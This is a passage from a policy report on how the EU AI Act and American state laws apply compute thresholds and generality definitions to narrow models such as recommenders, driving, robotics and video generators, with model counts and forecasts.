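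A more basic gap is models that developers never announce. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Epoch researchers Rahman, Owen and You (2024) wrote that they didn't know how many such models their search had missed. They also had trouble with commercial software, especially in cybersecurity and business services, because its makers rarely disclose which model it uses. Both problems affect the claim that thresholds catch too many models, since a company is most likely to stay silent about a model it keeps for its own use.

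Epoch does not report searching for recommender systems or driving models. Companies mostly build these for their own websites and vehicles, where no public leaderboard compares them. Their absence from Epoch's list is therefore weak evidence that none have passed 10^25 FLOP.

Official figures don't yet fill these gaps. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026) describes the duties for systemic-risk models but doesn't give the number of such models. Later in August, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright and summaries of their training data. The copyright and summary duties apply to providers of general-purpose models of any size, so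 this figure doesn't show how many companies have models above the threshold. Separate requests covered safety and security, but the Commission didn't name the recipients.

### The mix at a hundredth of the threshold

Smaller models give some idea of what might cross the threshold next. At 10^23 FLOP, one hundredth of the EU threshold, there are kinds of models that don't appear at 10^25. The lower figure also matters legally because the European Commission's *General FAQ* uses it to help identify general-purpose models among those that generate language, or images or video from text.

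In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues found 81 models with confirmed training compute above 10^23 FLOP. Sixty-nine were language models and five combined language with vision. The remaining seven, about 9%, worked with audio, images or games instead of text. Another 86 models might have been above 10^23 FLOP but had no confirmed figure, and a higher proportion of these generated images or video or controlled robots. This is partly because some developers don't disclose training details. Runway, for example, didn't publish them for its Gen-2 video generator. A count restricted to well-documented models will therefore tend to miss the narrow ones.

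By October 2024 the total had reached 221, according to Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024). This apparently combines 127 models with known compute and 94 that probably qualified. Of the 221, 198 were language models. The other 23, or about 10%, included image and video generators, models of biological sequences and robotics models.

Models outside language make up about a tenth of the total at both levels, though the match is partly a coincidence because it depends on three speculative entries at the higher level. The share of narrow models at 10^23 FLOP is probably higher than a tenth, because Epoch's language group at that level includes some models that write code and some that predict protein sequences, which a regulator might regard as specialised.

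Training compute in a field with models at 10^23 FLOP would have to grow a hundredfold to reach the EU threshold of 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a field at 10^23 FLOP in October 2024 would reach the threshold in the second half of 2027. At fourfold growth a year, it would take until early 2028.

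Biology and robotics may not grow that fast. The first two models above 10^23 FLOP, in 2017, were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built to play the board game Go. Rahman and colleagues found no later game-playing models even at 10^23 FLOP, so a forecast based on those two could have greatly overestimated how many there would be today. Image generation may not need enormous training runs. In mid-2025 Recraft V3 was near the top of the image leaderboards, although Epoch thought its developer probably lacked the resources to use 10^25 FLOP. Narrow models will become common above the threshold only in fields where developers expect the extra compute to be worth the money.

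### Forecasts of the count

Two forecasts from spring 2025 estimate how many models will cross fixed thresholds. Both use Epoch's records of "notable" models, which are chosen for their performance, citations, number of users, training cost or historical importance.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects the size of the largest training run in each future year from spending on chips for that run, computation per dollar and the length of the run. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. Epoch then assumed that other models would trail the largest one in roughly the pattern seen since 2010, with an adjustment for the number close to the frontier, and that the annual number of notable models would grow by 18% each year. Epoch drew models at random from this distribution and counted those above a given threshold.

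Epoch's median scenario has about ten models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2026 and more than 200 at the start of 2030. In its two extreme scenarios, the 2030 count is 61 if spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion and few companies stay near the frontier, and 528 if spending reaches $1 trillion and many companies compete. When Epoch applied a simplified version of the method to data up to 2022, its predictions of new models in 2024 were off by five on average across four thresholds. Starting from 2019, they were off by 8.5.

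Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started instead from the total compute available for AI. They combined two estimates of its yearly growth, 3.4-fold from a detailed forecast and 6.3-fold from past data, and gave the lower one three times the weight, for an average of about 4.1-fold. They assigned 40% of the compute in 2025 and 2026 to training models for release, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this among models using a pattern in the data from 2017 to 2023, in which models ten times larger accounted for about ten times as much of the total compute. Finally, they ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs, including the largest training run's share of the compute.

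| End of year | Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | about 30 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | |
| 2029 | | | over 200 |

The figures are median cumulative counts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The two methods nearly agree for 2026 and then diverge. Because they share most of their data, the early agreement only modestly supports either one. When Kumar and Manning applied their method to the years 2020 through 2023, their intervals did contain all the actual counts.

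Epoch's projection is already hard to check. It projected ten models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, but Epoch's published estimates identify only Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4, and the estimates for the last two are speculative. The other seven could be among the models that have no estimate. Growth may also have been slower than in the median scenario. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, whereas 4.6-fold growth would have raised the record from 5 × 10^26 to about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP within a year. Secrecy could also explain why no larger run is known, but Epoch's estimate for GPT-5 is barely higher than its estimate for GPT-4.5, which suggests that at least one leading company improved its main model without a much larger run.

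Neither forecast divides future models by kind. If video generators kept their 9% share, they would make up about 15 of the 165 models that Kumar and Manning expect above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028. General models that have fallen behind the frontier would be a larger group. On the median figures, about half of the 165 would be below 10^26 FLOP, and only 27 would be above 10^27. The amount of over-inclusion will depend far more on whether those trailing models are still dangerous than on how a few video generators are classified.

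Kumar and Manning also warn that their counts don't match the number of models the law covers. Some models are available only in places such as China, and they were unsure whether image and video generators counted as general-purpose. The forecast also leaves out companies that could acquire duties of their own by modifying an existing model.

### Data that would settle the frequency question

The European Commission can best replace these estimates, because it receives the providers' notifications. Article 52(6) of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires the Commission to publish and update a list of these models while protecting trade secrets. A list that gave each model's kind and a rough range for its compute would answer much of the question without revealing how providers trained their models.

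Notifications would still miss models whose developers have decided that the definitions exclude them. For example, a company with a very large recommender system may never notify the Commission. Counting such models would require developers to report compute for every large training run, whatever the model does, which Rahman and colleagues asked them to do voluntarily. Anyone can already repeat the count by kind of model using the data file for Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), which Epoch updates daily, but the result will be poor as long as developers withhold compute figures.

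A complete list would also need test results, because the kind of model is only a rough guide to its risk. If the three video generators are harmless and all 30 general models are dangerous enough to deserve the extra duties, over-inclusion is 3 out of 33, or 9%. If tests showed that ten of the general models were also too weak to contribute to a catastrophe, it would be 13 out of 33, or 39%.

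## How legal definitions leave narrow models out

The EU's compute threshold applies only to general-purpose models, and the American states' thresholds apply only to foundation models, so a model too narrow to meet these definitions falls outside the thresholds no matter how much compute its training used.

The legal definitions exclude few, if any, of the 33 models on Epoch's list, because the European Commission treats generating language or making video from text as a sign of generality. The definitions mostly exclude models that public lists rarely include, such as those that forecast weather or steer cars, so nobody knows how often they prevent over-inclusion.

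### The EU's definition of a general-purpose model

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model by its abilities, regardless of how the provider puts it on the market. The model must display "significant generality", be able to competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and be suitable for building into a variety of other systems or applications. The article mentions self-supervised training on large amounts of data, in which a model learns by predicting parts of the data from other parts, but only as a typical case. The definition excludes models still in research, development or prototyping.

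The article contains no numbers, but recital 98, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's binding articles, comes closer to a measurable test. Under this recital, a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision. Read literally, that would include a big weather model, which can learn by predicting tomorrow's recorded weather from today's.

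The European Commission based its test on this recital and the next one, which calls large generative models a typical example of general-purpose AI models. Paragraph 17 of the text it approved in July 2025 sets out an "indicative criterion" with two parts. The model must be trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and it must be able to generate language (written or spoken), images from text, or video from text. The Commission counts computer code as text.

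The 10^23 FLOP figure is meant to match a model with one billion parameters trained on a lot of data. At six operations per parameter per token, a model of that size would reach it after about 17 trillion tokens. The match is loose, since the small language model in the Commission's worked example has almost four times the one billion parameters mentioned in the recital but still falls just short of 10^23 FLOP.

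An earlier draft used 10^22. The Commission raised the figure because the models below 10^23 among its reference examples came from universities and research non-profits, and it didn't consider them representative of what the Act should cover. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, notes that meeting the criterion created a rebuttable presumption in the draft that the model was general-purpose, but is only an indication in the final version. Under a presumption, the provider would normally have had to disprove the classification, whereas an indication is one piece of evidence among others.

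The Commission favours language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission thinks no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. It accepts that image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but includes those that work from text because they can produce many kinds of images and video and so serve many purposes.

Paragraph 20 allows exceptions in both directions. A model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if it lacks significant generality or cannot competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and a model that fails the criterion is general-purpose if it has both that generality and that competence. A model that produces no language can therefore still be general-purpose. The Austrian regulator RTR likewise advises that classification models, which sort inputs into categories, can fall under the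 definition.

These questions come up far more often at 10^23 FLOP than at the systemic-risk threshold. Shortly before the duties began in August 2025, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cited an Epoch count of at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be. Most of them will never face the extra safety duties that come with the systemic-risk threshold.

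### The Commission's examples of narrow models

The European Commission illustrates the exception with eight kinds of model that use 10^24 FLOP, ten times the indicative figure, but still fall outside the definition.

| Trained specifically for | Criterion met, according to the Commission? | Reason the model is outside |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing speech | yes, it generates text | narrow set of tasks |
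| Generating speech from text | yes, it generates speech | narrow set of tasks |
| Increasing image resolution | yes, it generates images | narrow set of tasks |
| Filling in damaged images | yes, it generates images | narrow set of tasks |
| Generating music from prompts and lyrics | yes, sung lyrics count as speech | narrow set of tasks |
| Generating sound effects | yes, it can produce poor speech | narrow set of tasks |
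| Playing chess or video games | no | fails the criterion, and narrow |
| Modelling weather or physical systems | no | fails the criterion, and narrow |

The chess and weather developers are in the safer position, because their models do not meet the criterion and are in fact narrow. A transcription model meets the criterion, so its developer has to rely on the exception and needs to be confident that the model can do nothing else well. This could become difficult if the model also translates speech, summarises meetings and answers questions about them.

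The Commission doesn't apply its own wording entirely consistently. Paragraph 17 covers models that generate images from text, but an upscaler starts from an image and may never receive text. The Commission still treats it as meeting the criterion, then excludes it as narrow. The upscaler would be excluded either way, but the example suggests that officials may read the criterion more broadly than it is written.

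More compute would not change these results, so a chess model trained with 10^26 FLOP would also be outside the EU's extra duties, and its developer would not have to ask for an exemption.

In each of its narrow examples, the Commission places the model outside the definition on the condition that it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks. It doesn't explain how a provider would establish that, so the examples illustrate easy cases but provide no method for deciding hard ones.

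### The American definitions

The revoked Executive Order 14110 had a demanding definition of a "dual-use foundation model" and a much cruder interim rule. To meet the definition, a model had to be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and be usable across a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it did, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons.

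Neither the EU nor California includes danger in its definition in this way. If officials could have applied the order's definition accurately, it would have caught almost no harmless models, because they would have failed the last condition. But there was no agreed way to test for that condition, so the order told the Secretary of Commerce to define technical conditions for deciding which models companies had to report, and it set a stopgap until then. Alongside the separate threshold for biological models, the stopgap covered "any model" trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not the model was general or dangerous.

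The words "any model" made it difficult to argue that the stopgap was narrower than it looked, though a company could have pointed out that the order placed the reporting duties on companies developing potential dual-use foundation models.

California's SB 53 returned to a definition based on breadth. Its threshold of 10^26 operations applies only to foundation models, which it defines as models trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A model that fails any of these three conditions is not a frontier model, however much compute was used to train it.

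California's definition differs from the EU's in ways that could change which models are covered. The EU's test concerns what a model can competently do, while California also considers what its developer designed it to do. Suppose a company designs a model for one purpose and discovers that it is good at many others. The EU would probably classify it as general-purpose, but the company could argue in California that it never designed the model for generality. California's third condition covers what a model could be adapted to do, not just what it does now, but a model that meets only that condition falls outside the definition.

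New York moved from a compute rule to a generality rule within a year. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature first passed, in June 2025, applied its compute threshold and $100 million cost test to any "AI model", a term that covered practically any software that uses machine learning to turn inputs into outputs. The bill also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. A cost test exempts developers with little money, but not a rich company with a narrow model.

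The amended version follows California's definition of covered models, so it has the generality filter that the original lacked. This change received less attention than the new revenue test, but it matters more for over-inclusion because it excludes narrow models regardless of their developer's revenue. Illinois's SB 315 also applies its threshold to foundation models.

### One weather model under every definition

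A hypothetical company trains a weather model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the American threshold and twenty times the EU's. The model learns from decades of satellite, radar and weather-station records and outputs a grid of numbers for temperature, pressure, wind and rain. It cannot produce text, speech or pictures from a prompt. Nothing like it appears on Epoch's list, so the example tests the laws' wording and does not describe a case that regulators are known to face.

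| Law | Generality filter | The weather model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | yes | outside |
| Executive Order 14110, main definition (revoked) | yes, plus a danger test | outside |
| Executive Order 14110, interim rule (revoked) | no | covered |
| California SB 53 | yes | outside |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | no, but a cost test | probably covered |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | yes | outside |
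| Illinois SB 315 | yes | outside, if its definition matches California's |

In the EU, the model falls outside the definition because it does not meet the language part of the criterion, and the fact that it works in only one field supports the same conclusion. The best argument for including it, a literal reading of recital 98, is weak because the article itself requires a wide range of distinct tasks and the Commission names weather models as an example of what the definition excludes.

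The interim federal rule would have covered the model based on compute alone. Its developer would have had to report on the training, the model's security and the results of safety tests, although the model couldn't help anyone build a weapon. Under New York's original bill, coverage depends on the price of chips. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for a 10^26 run implies about $140 million for this one, which is over the limit. If chip rental had been 30% cheaper, the run would have cost $98 million and the bill would not have covered the same model. A small, fast version distilled from it for use on ships might also have needed its own safety protocol.

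The weather model clearly fails California's second condition, because the company designed it to output weather, and failing one condition is enough to put it outside the definition. The first and third conditions are debatable. Decades of observations from the whole planet are a lot of data but arguably not broad data, and someone might adapt the model to forecast air pollution, ocean waves or harvests.

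None of the laws now in force or due to take effect in January appears to cover this model. The two rules that would have covered it are the revoked order's stopgap and a version of the New York bill that legislators replaced before it took effect. Critics who cite weather models as an example of over-inclusion are therefore describing the effect of compute thresholds without a generality filter.

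The answer is less certain if the company also trains the same model on a large collection of web pages so that it can write forecasts in plain language and answer farmers' questions. The model would then generate text, which points towards general-purpose status under the EU's criterion. The Commission also refers to broad training text when it describes a typical general-purpose language model. If the company instead uses a separate language model to write the bulletins, the weather model stays outside the definition and only the language model needs checking, even though the product may look the same to a farmer.

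### What counts as a distinct task

The laws depend on how broad a model is, but there is no agreed way to measure breadth. The weather model predicts temperature, wind, rain and the paths of storms, which could be counted as four tasks or one. A transcription model that handles a hundred languages performs the same task in each. The European Commission accepts that it cannot list every ability or task that would make a model general, and calls training compute an imperfect proxy for generality.

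The Commission's examples suggest that it groups tasks by type of activity. It treats "playing chess or video games" as a narrow set, even though video games differ greatly from one another. Yet it applies another standard to pictures. A text-to-image model counts as potentially general because it can produce a wide range of visual outputs, while a model that turns text prompts into music counts as narrow if it makes only music, even in many styles. An image developer could reasonably ask why varied pictures count as varied tasks when varied songs don't. One possible answer is that pictures serve more purposes, from advertising to technical drawings, but the Commission doesn't say how many purposes are enough.

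The word "competently" is just as open to interpretation. The sound-effects model in the examples can produce speech, but clearly not competently, because it cannot keep the content consistent over a short conversation. A medical model that writes mediocre computer code is harder to judge, because its code might be useless to a software company but good enough for a beginner.

The definitions also test for breadth, although the underlying concern is danger. A model that only designs toxins could fall outside every definition with a generality filter. The revoked order's separate biological threshold was meant to address such models. A stricter generality test would exempt more harmless specialized models, along with any dangerous ones.

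### Providers classify themselves

No official has to approve a provider's decision that its model is too narrow to count as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* tells providers to review their own obligations and lists the documents they should submit to the AI Office. The list includes notifications of systemic-risk models and reports of serious incidents, but no document for a company that trained a very large model and concluded that it wasn't general-purpose.

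This is easy for honest developers of narrow models, who file nothing and wait for no decision. But a company with a borderline model also makes the first judgement itself, using a vague test, and has a financial interest in the result. A provider that later contests systemic-risk status has to produce the evidence, but one that never accepts the general-purpose label doesn't reach that procedure.

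If a provider mistakenly fails to notify the European Commission of a general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider. The extra duties apply from the moment the model met the legal condition, so the provider will have been in breach since then. A cautious company might therefore accept duties for a model that doesn't need them. That would also be over-inclusion, but caused by uncertainty about the definition rather than by the definition itself.

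Enforcement has begun to put some pressure on these private decisions. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests sent on 24 August 2026 show that the office expects providers to have already checked the criteria for general-purpose and systemic-risk status. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, so an employee or customer who knows that a supposedly narrow model does much more can now report it. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents providers and sees the process from their side. The requests also went to companies that the office already regards as providers of general-purpose models, so they are little guide to companies that have quietly classified themselves out.

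### What would settle the boundary

The Commission could define a test for "a wide range of distinct tasks". It would choose families of tasks, such as translation, programming, legal analysis and image editing, set a level of competence for each, and state how many families a model must pass. Officials could then run the test on models near the boundary and publish the results. If transcription, music and weather models passed in one or two families while chatbots passed in most, the vagueness of the definition would matter little. If many models fell in between, that would show that the definition leaves many cases to the provider's discretion.

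The European Commission has said that it may take benchmarks into account in future. It prefers a simple criterion mainly to avoid burdening the many small developers who have to check their status. That reason is much weaker above 10^25 FLOP, where a developer has already spent millions of dollars on compute and could afford a few days of testing. Developers below that level could keep using the simple criterion.

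A test still wouldn't show how many models the definitions exclude. Requiring developers to report those models to the AI Office would probably need new legislation, because the current duty to notify covers only general-purpose models.

The guidelines on the definition don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority. To settle what the definition means, the Court would need a real dispute over a borderline model, and the easy examples in the guidelines are unlikely to lead to one.

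## Recommender, driving and robotics models

The highest published compute estimate for a robot-control model is about a quarter of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, and Waymo's published driving research used a tiny fraction of it. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists no recommender, driving or robotics models. Large advertising recommenders are the most likely of these to have crossed the threshold, but Meta has described its own in some detail without giving total training compute. Definitions based on generality exclude most of these models regardless of compute, and the main exceptions are robot controllers built on a general language model.

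### Why recommenders need so much compute

A recommender predicts which post, video or advertisement a person will respond to. It learns from records of what people view, click and buy, and a large platform produces new records constantly. Many recommenders have huge embedding tables, which hold a row of learned numbers for each user or item.

These embedding tables can make a recommender's training compute look much larger than it is. Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) describes the Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM), which is behind the ads on Instagram and Facebook. GEM has trillions of parameters in its embedding tables but only billions of "dense" parameters in the rest of the network. Each training example uses only a few rows of the tables, so estimating compute as six times all the parameters times all the training data could overstate it about a thousandfold. The tables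 mainly take up memory and require chips to exchange a lot of data. Much of the arithmetic comes from processing people's activity histories, which range from hundreds to tens of thousands of tokens.

Zhai and colleagues (2024) found in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* that the quality of Meta's generative recommenders rose predictably with training compute, up to about the scale of the language model GPT-3. Training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Compute for robotic manipulation*, which is about 3% of the EU threshold.

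GEM came later and is probably much larger. Meta (2025) called it the industry's largest foundation model for recommendation and claimed to have trained it "at the scale of large language models". That phrase is imprecise, since the language models in this report range from less than 10^23 FLOP to 5 × 10^26. By August 2026, Meta was training GEM on several thousand of the latest chips and had quadrupled its training FLOP in a year. Meta had doubled the efficiency of training, to 20–25% of the chips' peak speed, so the other doubling must have come from more or faster chips, or from longer training.

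The hardware formula can be used to roughly estimate the total. Suppose Meta used 4,000 chips, each with a peak of 2 × 10^15 operations per second, at 22.5% utilisation. They would perform about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP a day and reach 10^25 after 64 days. With 8,000 chips it would take 32 days, and with 2,000 chips about 129. The assumed speed is close to that of Nvidia's B200 chip at 16-bit precision. The B200 is a reasonable guess because PyTorch's *Generalized Dot-Product Attention* reports testing a piece of GEM's software on B200s in Meta's clusters. The length of GEM's training is unknown, so this calculation can't show whether GEM is above or below the threshold.

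Running a recommender also takes a lot of computing power. According to Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026), an advertising system has to rank thousands of advertisements within milliseconds and process millions of candidates every second. None of that counts as training compute, so a company can spend heavily on computing for recommendations without having a model above the threshold.

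### Where one training run ends

Advertisements and people's interests change quickly, so developers often keep training a recommender on new events after they start using it. Meta doesn't give GEM's retraining schedule. If the hypothetical cluster above trained the same model every day, the model's legal status would depend on how many days of training counted as a single run.

| Period counted as one run | Training compute | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
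|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP | no | no |
| 30 days | 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP | no | no |
| One year | 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP | yes | no |
| Two years | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP | yes | yes |

If the developer trains each version from random parameters, every version has its own compute total. If the developer continues from yesterday's model, all the earlier training has contributed to today's version. The EU's cumulative count includes fine-tuning as well as the main training run, which suggests adding all of this training together. But then any model that a developer keeps updating will eventually exceed any threshold. It may be no more capable than it was a year earlier, because much of the new training only replaces outdated information.

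If a regulator counted each day's training separately, a developer could divide one huge run into small pieces and never reach the threshold. The regulator could instead count all compute since the developer last started from scratch, or all compute in the past twelve months. The first rule would still penalise a company that never restarts, while the second would leave out older training that the model may still depend on. The regulator could also test the model whenever its total compute reaches a new multiple of the threshold, which would at least show whether the extra compute had made it more capable.

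None of this is likely to decide GEM's status. The model predicts clicks and purchases, so it doesn't meet the language, image and video part of the European Commission's criterion, and it lacks the general output that California's definition requires. Meta's use of the term "foundation model" for GEM doesn't make it one in the legal sense. The counting problem is more serious for a chatbot that learns continuously, because the definitions would cover the chatbot.

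### Driving models

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, has studied how driving models improve with compute. For *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Each model received five seconds of information about the road, traffic lights and nearby movement, then predicted how eight road users would move over the next eleven seconds.

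The largest of these models had only 118 million parameters. The researchers later spent 10^15 FLOP adapting each model to follow a route, which was about a thousandth of the compute used to originally train the smallest one. The smallest model's original training must therefore have taken around 10^18 FLOP. The study's training budgets spanned more than two orders of magnitude, so the largest was probably a little over 10^20 FLOP.

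The usual formula gives a similar answer. The dataset had 541 million examples of 849 tokens each, so one pass through it with the largest model would take at most:

6 × (1.18 × 10^8) × (5.41 × 10^8 × 849) ≈ 3.3 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about one thirty-thousandth of the EU threshold, and it is an overestimate because each token goes through only part of the network. Two of the other driving studies that Baniodeh and colleagues review used even less compute. A study by the self-driving company Nuro stayed below 10^17 FLOP, and a study of a model similar to Waymo's went up to 3 × 10^17 FLOP.

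With more training compute, the Waymo models predicted movement more accurately and had fewer failures in simulation, including collisions and driving much more timidly or aggressively than a human. But the best model for a given amount of compute was about 50 times smaller than the best language model for the same compute. Its ideal size grew in proportion to C^0.63 and the ideal number of examples to C^0.44, where C is training compute. If compute rose from 10^20 to 10^25 FLOP, the ideal model would therefore be about 1,400 times larger and train on about 160 times as many examples.

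This extrapolation is very uncertain because it covers five orders of magnitude, and the study covered little more than two. The improvements were also beginning to level off, possibly because the dataset was too small. In addition, a car has to run its model in real time on an onboard computer, which limits the model's size. A developer could get around this by training a very large model and distilling a smaller one for the car.

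Waymo's research models are also separate from the system in its cars. They took a processed description of the scene as input, and a model that learns directly from camera footage could need much more compute. Baniodeh and colleagues don't give the total training compute for the deployed system.

Tesla's shareholder update for the last quarter of 2024 described a cluster of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips at its Texas factory, but gave no training-compute total for any single driving model. At 50% utilisation, the cluster could perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, in less than five days. Its size doesn't show whether Tesla has trained a driving model with that much compute, because a company can divide a cluster among many experiments, failed runs and unrelated products. At the same utilisation, a 30-day run would use 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP on a tenth of the chips, which is below the threshold,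 and 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP on all of them, which is above it.

### Robots and inherited compute

Training-compute estimates are easier to find for models that control object-handling robots. Epoch AI finds that the largest of these models typically use about 1% of the compute of frontier models in other fields. The table shows some of its estimates through June 2025.

| Model | Date | Estimated FLOP | Starting point |
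|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Rubik's cube robot | October 2019 | 8.6 × 10^20 | trained from scratch in simulation |
| PaLM-SayCan | August 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | Google's PaLM language model |
| Figure's Helix | February 2025 | 8.8 × 10^22 | vision-language model |
| Physical Intelligence's π0.5 | April 2025 | 6.1 × 10^22 | vision-language model |
| Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5 | June 2025 | 5.8 × 10^23 | vision-language model |
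| Cosmos-Predict1, tuned on robot data | June 2025 | 1.4 × 10^24 | video-generation model |

When a company builds a robot controller on a vision-language model, which processes both pictures and text, the compute used to train that model can count toward the controller's total under the EU rules. Epoch gives PaLM-SayCan, which is built on PaLM, exactly the same compute as PaLM, so essentially none of its total came from training on robots. The total for a model trained from scratch is better evidence of how much compute its developer used to teach it to control a robot.

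*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reports that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial robotics tasks now starts from a pretrained model. That model isn't always a language model, since Skild AI pretrains on simulations of many kinds of robot and Generalist AI on records of real robots handling objects. The paper also describes a Toyota Research Institute comparison, with 1,800 real-world trials and 47,000 simulated ones, in which a fine-tuned general robot model did at least as well as single-task models on nearly all tasks.

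Even so, robot developers don't usually start from the largest models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) explains that small vision-language models are already good enough for the language and image tasks robots need. Robot controllers built on these small models therefore inherit little training compute.

Robot models could reach the EU threshold if developers start from bigger models. Epoch's trend line for training compute in the leading robot models grows about 4.5-fold a year and reaches 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in August 2025. It would reach the EU threshold if it continued for another year. But the highest estimates in Epoch's data belong to two PaLM-based systems from 2022, so the line may overstate how fast training compute for robot models is growing.

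Suppose a company takes a general model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 10^23 FLOP of training on robot data. The resulting controller exceeds the threshold, but 99.5% of its compute came from the original model. If it can still write code and answer questions about chemistry, there is good reason to regulate it like the original. If it can produce only motor commands, it may be too narrow for the definition, but regulators would have to test whether a little fine-tuning restores the lost abilities.

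Some companies keep the general model separate from the controller that moves the robot's arms. Figure connects its robots to OpenAI's models over the internet, and Elon Musk has described xAI's Grok as a future coordinator for Tesla's humanoid robots, according to Rivière and Denain. The general model can then have frontier duties because of its own compute and abilities, while the controller remains a much smaller model.

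### The laws that already cover these systems

The most serious worry about recommenders is their influence on elections and public debate. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess such risks, reduce them and submit to independent audits. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, makes those duties the starting point for assessing AI built into these platforms. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards and, according to Mondaq, is solely responsible for enforcing the Act against these systems. The Digital Services Act's duties apply according to a platform's number of users, so nobody has to decide when a recommender's training run ended.

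The US has no comprehensive federal equivalent of the Digital Services Act. A company whose recommender falls outside the state frontier laws may therefore have no comparable duty to assess the system's effects on public debate.

The obvious harm from driving models is death or injury on the road. EU vehicle-approval law requires manufacturers to show that an automated driving system is safe before they sell it, and the AI Act leaves most vehicle requirements to that law. In the US, federal regulators can order recalls of unsafe vehicles. These rules apply to the finished vehicle, including the model and other parts that affect safety, such as brakes and sensors.

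Robots can crush, cut or hit people, and machinery law mainly governs these risks. The European Union's July amendments gave that law a larger role, leaving only a few AI Act provisions that apply directly to AI-enabled machinery. The European Commission must now add equivalent AI safety requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until they do, ordinary machinery law covers robots without those requirements.

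### Whether frontier rules should cover them too

The argument for leaving these systems out is that frontier safety tests cover the wrong dangers. Testing whether a driving model notices a pedestrian at night could save lives, but it is useless to test whether the model can help make a biological weapon. California's definition of catastrophic risk supports this division. Even a crash that killed more than 50 people would normally fall outside it, because the definition doesn't list ordinary road accidents.

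Robots also have practical limits that make a catastrophe unlikely for now. Rivière and Denain found that most commercial robots that handle objects do simple tasks in controlled places such as warehouses. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded only about 52% of the time on a set of difficult tasks, including using a key.

The opposing argument is that companies run the same model in many places at once. A faulty update could affect 100,000 cars on the same day, even if each crash is a separate incident. On a platform with a billion users, a recommender that changed the political views of one user in a thousand would influence a million people. The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on society as a whole, so a recommender might cause that kind of harm and still be exempt because it isn't general-purpose.

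The frontier rules leave a real gap by not covering recommenders and driving models, but compute thresholds are a poor way to close it. Waymo's research models used so little compute that a threshold low enough to include them would also cover an enormous number of ordinary language models. A rule based on how many people use a recommender, or how many vehicles run the same software, would target the source of the harm more closely. The Digital Services Act already bases some rules for platforms on their number of users, so critics who think recommenders get too little scrutiny would gain more from stronger audits under that law than from adding recommenders to the frontier rules.

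## Image and video generation models

Definitions exclude most recommenders and driving models, but text-to-video models can count as general-purpose under the European Commission's guidelines. Three of them, OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3, may have taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train, which makes them the clearest current candidates for over-inclusion. The AI Act's extra duties are for models that match or exceed "the most advanced models". Whether the three video models qualify depends largely on whether they are compared with all models or only with other video generators, which the Act doesn't specify.

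### How much compute video takes

Epoch AI guessed the training compute of Sora and Veo by comparing them with Movie Gen, a video generator that Meta described in 2024. Epoch puts Movie Gen slightly under 10^25 FLOP. It placed Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3 above the threshold because Sora and Veo 2 did better than Movie Gen with users and on leaderboards, and because OpenAI and Google had enough chips for a larger training run.

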